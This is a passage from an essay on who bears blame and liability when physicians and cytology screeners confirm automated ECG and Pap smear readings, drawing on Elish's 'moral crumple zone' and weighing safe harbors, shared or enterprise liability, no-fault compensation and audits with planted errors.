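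Reddy was motivated by money rather than liability, since he could hire an assistant for a fraction of a radiologist's pay. An honest cardiologist who signs too quickly may have other reasons, such as a long queue, trust in the machine or a belief that the treating physician has already checked. No researchers seem to have asked confirming physicians why they sign without a full look.

The drop in edits at Cedars-Sinai between 2011 and 2023 could equally mean that physicians were checking less closely or that the software had improved. The studies of AI advice also show that people can examine a machine's work and still miss its errors, so an uncorrected error is weak evidence that the signer never looked.

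### The moral crumple zone

The person who signs may become what Madeleine Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society Research Institute, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can protect an automated system in the same way, by taking the blame for a failure over which he or she had little control. The public goes on trusting the technology, and the designers and managers escape notice.

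One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. But the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and the stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became extreme and started again whenever they began to correct it. Airbus also knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

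Elish also points out that regulators certified an autopilot as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over. Under that standard, a failed handover could only be the pilot's fault. The maker of an ECG program is in a similar position when it tells physicians to review every reading, even if the hospital never gives them enough time.

Suppose a hospital expects a cardiologist to confirm 300 ECGs in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The cardiologist can see the tracing and change the text, but the hospital chose the software and set the pace. If a patient sues over one of those readings, a jury may hear much more about the cardiologist's mistake than about the schedule. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim similarly write that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology.

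The crumple zone idea fits some readers better than others. A cardiologist with plenty of time who ignores an obvious heart attack on the tracing has a great deal of control and deserves the blame. At the other extreme, a cytotechnologist whose imager showed only normal fields had no way of seeing the error. Elish discusses a comparable exception, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The readers most likely to end up in the crumple zone are those in between, who could have spotted the error in theory but had little chance in practice.

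The main reply is that a named signer keeps someone responsible. Without one, the hospital could blame the maker, the maker could blame the way staff recorded the ECG, and the patient might have nobody to hold to account. A doctor who has to sign also has a reason to complain about a bad program or an impossible workload. Elish partly agrees, writing that it is reasonable to hold people accountable because machines can't answer to society in the same way. She adds that her article is about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability.

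The reply is convincing only if the signer has the time, information and authority to reject the machine's reading. Patients can see from the name on a report whom to ask, but requiring a signature doesn't help catch an error that the signer had no real chance to find. The hospital or laboratory that controls those conditions should be accountable too.

### Which reforms would change how people read?

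The legal protection that the American Medical Association is seeking for physicians could take the form of a safe harbor, a rule that protects doctors from liability if they follow a defined procedure. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, say that the question of who is liable has become more urgent as the use of AI with less direct oversight grows.

A safe harbor's effect on checking depends on what a doctor must do to qualify for it. The earlier example assumed one payment per 20,000 missed errors. If a quick glance catches 40% of the machine's errors and careful review catches 80%, the doctor's expected liability is $1.50 per reading after a glance and 50 cents after careful review, so careful review saves the doctor $1. If a safe harbor protected only careful reviewers, their liability would fall to zero and the saving would rise to $1.50. If it protected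 everyone who used an approved machine, careful review would save nothing.

A conditional safe harbor therefore strengthens the incentive to check, though in this example not enough to justify a minute of checking that costs $3. It also needs a condition that is hard to fake. If the law required only a ticked box marked "tracing reviewed", it would encourage physicians to sign without checking. Someone else would have to compensate patients harmed by errors that a careful reader missed, or those patients would bear the loss themselves.

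Another approach is to share liability. In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for clinical AI, which it presents as a call for clear accountability. In it, the AMA divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework follows the AMA's earlier guidance on how organizations should govern AI, according to Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*.

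Sharing liability can leave each party with too little reason to prevent an error, even if it seems fair when several contributed to it. Suppose the minute of checking costs $3 and saves $4 in liability. A reader who bears 40% of the loss saves only $1.60, less than the minute costs, even though it is worthwhile for the group. Bettelheim also reports that the AMA has asked AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance. Such disclosure might help more, because a reader who knew which statements a program often gets wrong could use the minute where it would catch the most errors.

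Enterprise liability puts the whole loss on the hospital or laboratory, which would save the full $4 by paying for the $3 minute. The hospital or laboratory also sets the workload, buys the software and sees enough readings to learn which kinds go wrong. The change would matter more for ECGs, which independent cardiologists often read, because American laboratories already pay for most misread smears and the Irish health service is liable for its contractors. But a hospital worried about lawsuits could order defensive review for everybody. For example, requiring a second opinion before anyone deletes a machine's "possible infarct" would protect the hospital but send many healthy people for tests.

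Under no-fault compensation, an injured patient is paid without having to prove that anyone was careless. After the Morrissey ruling, Cliona Murphy told Reilly that Ireland should consider it, pointing to Denmark, Sweden, Finland and New Zealand. Her main concerns were children with cerebral palsy, whose parents must now find a mistake in an old heart tracing to get support, and doctors who avoid some specialties because of lawsuits.

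No-fault compensation for missed smears would spare women the argument over whether a careful screener could have missed the cells. But the scheme would still have to define which cancers it covered. Paying every woman who developed cancer after a negative smear would compensate for misses that no screener could have avoided, while paying only for avoidable misses would again require experts to judge which ones those were. No-fault would also remove the threat of damages, so pressure to read carefully would have to come from elsewhere, as it does from the Commissioner in New Zealand.

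Ireland was setting up a special tribunal for CervicalCheck claims, which Cian O'Carroll, the Morrisseys' solicitor, expected to be as confrontational as the High Court but without reporters in the room. He proposed a compromise to Reilly, in which a different tribunal would handle the women's claims without involving the laboratories, and the state would then pursue the laboratories itself. This would make the process easier for patients and keep the laboratories open to claims, but it would not make screeners less worried about being blamed.

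Audited review directly affects how people read, because someone regularly re-examines a sample of their work. The pathologist Richard DeMay favored judging smear errors against a laboratory's overall performance. In CancerNetwork's *Could lawsuits kill inexpensive imperfect Pap test*, he complains that malpractice litigation has created a "zero-error standard by default" and suggests that missing fewer than 15 to 20% of abnormal smears would be a realistic goal. Judging overall performance would identify a poor laboratory better than a single lawsuit does. But a laboratory with a good average can still misread one woman's slide carelessly, so its record should not decide her claim.

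A hospital could test cardiologists by planting a wrong diagnosis on one ECG in 200 and correcting any they missed before the report reached the patient's doctor. A cardiologist who confirmed 2,000 ECGs a month would see ten of these errors, and one who never looked would catch none. If careful review still caught 40 percentage points more errors, a penalty of $1,500 for each planted error missed would cover the $3 cost of the minute it takes (1/200 × 0.40 × $1,500). The penalty could be far smaller than a malpractice payment because the cardiologist would face it much more often, and malpractice insurance would be unlikely to cover it.

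Readers might resent being tested with planted errors, and some would learn to recognize them. Audits can also lead to lawsuits, as they did in Ireland, where the laboratories' own reviews became part of the case against them. The National Screening Service's *Implementation report Colposcopy staff experience 2018 cervical cancer audit* describes plans for a "Just Culture", which generally means encouraging staff to report mistakes without automatic punishment, and for personal reviews for women who develop cancer after screening. These two aims conflict, because a woman who learns from her review that someone misread her smear may well decide to sue. A hospital could avoid much of that conflict by using planted errors, because they would not have harmed any patient.
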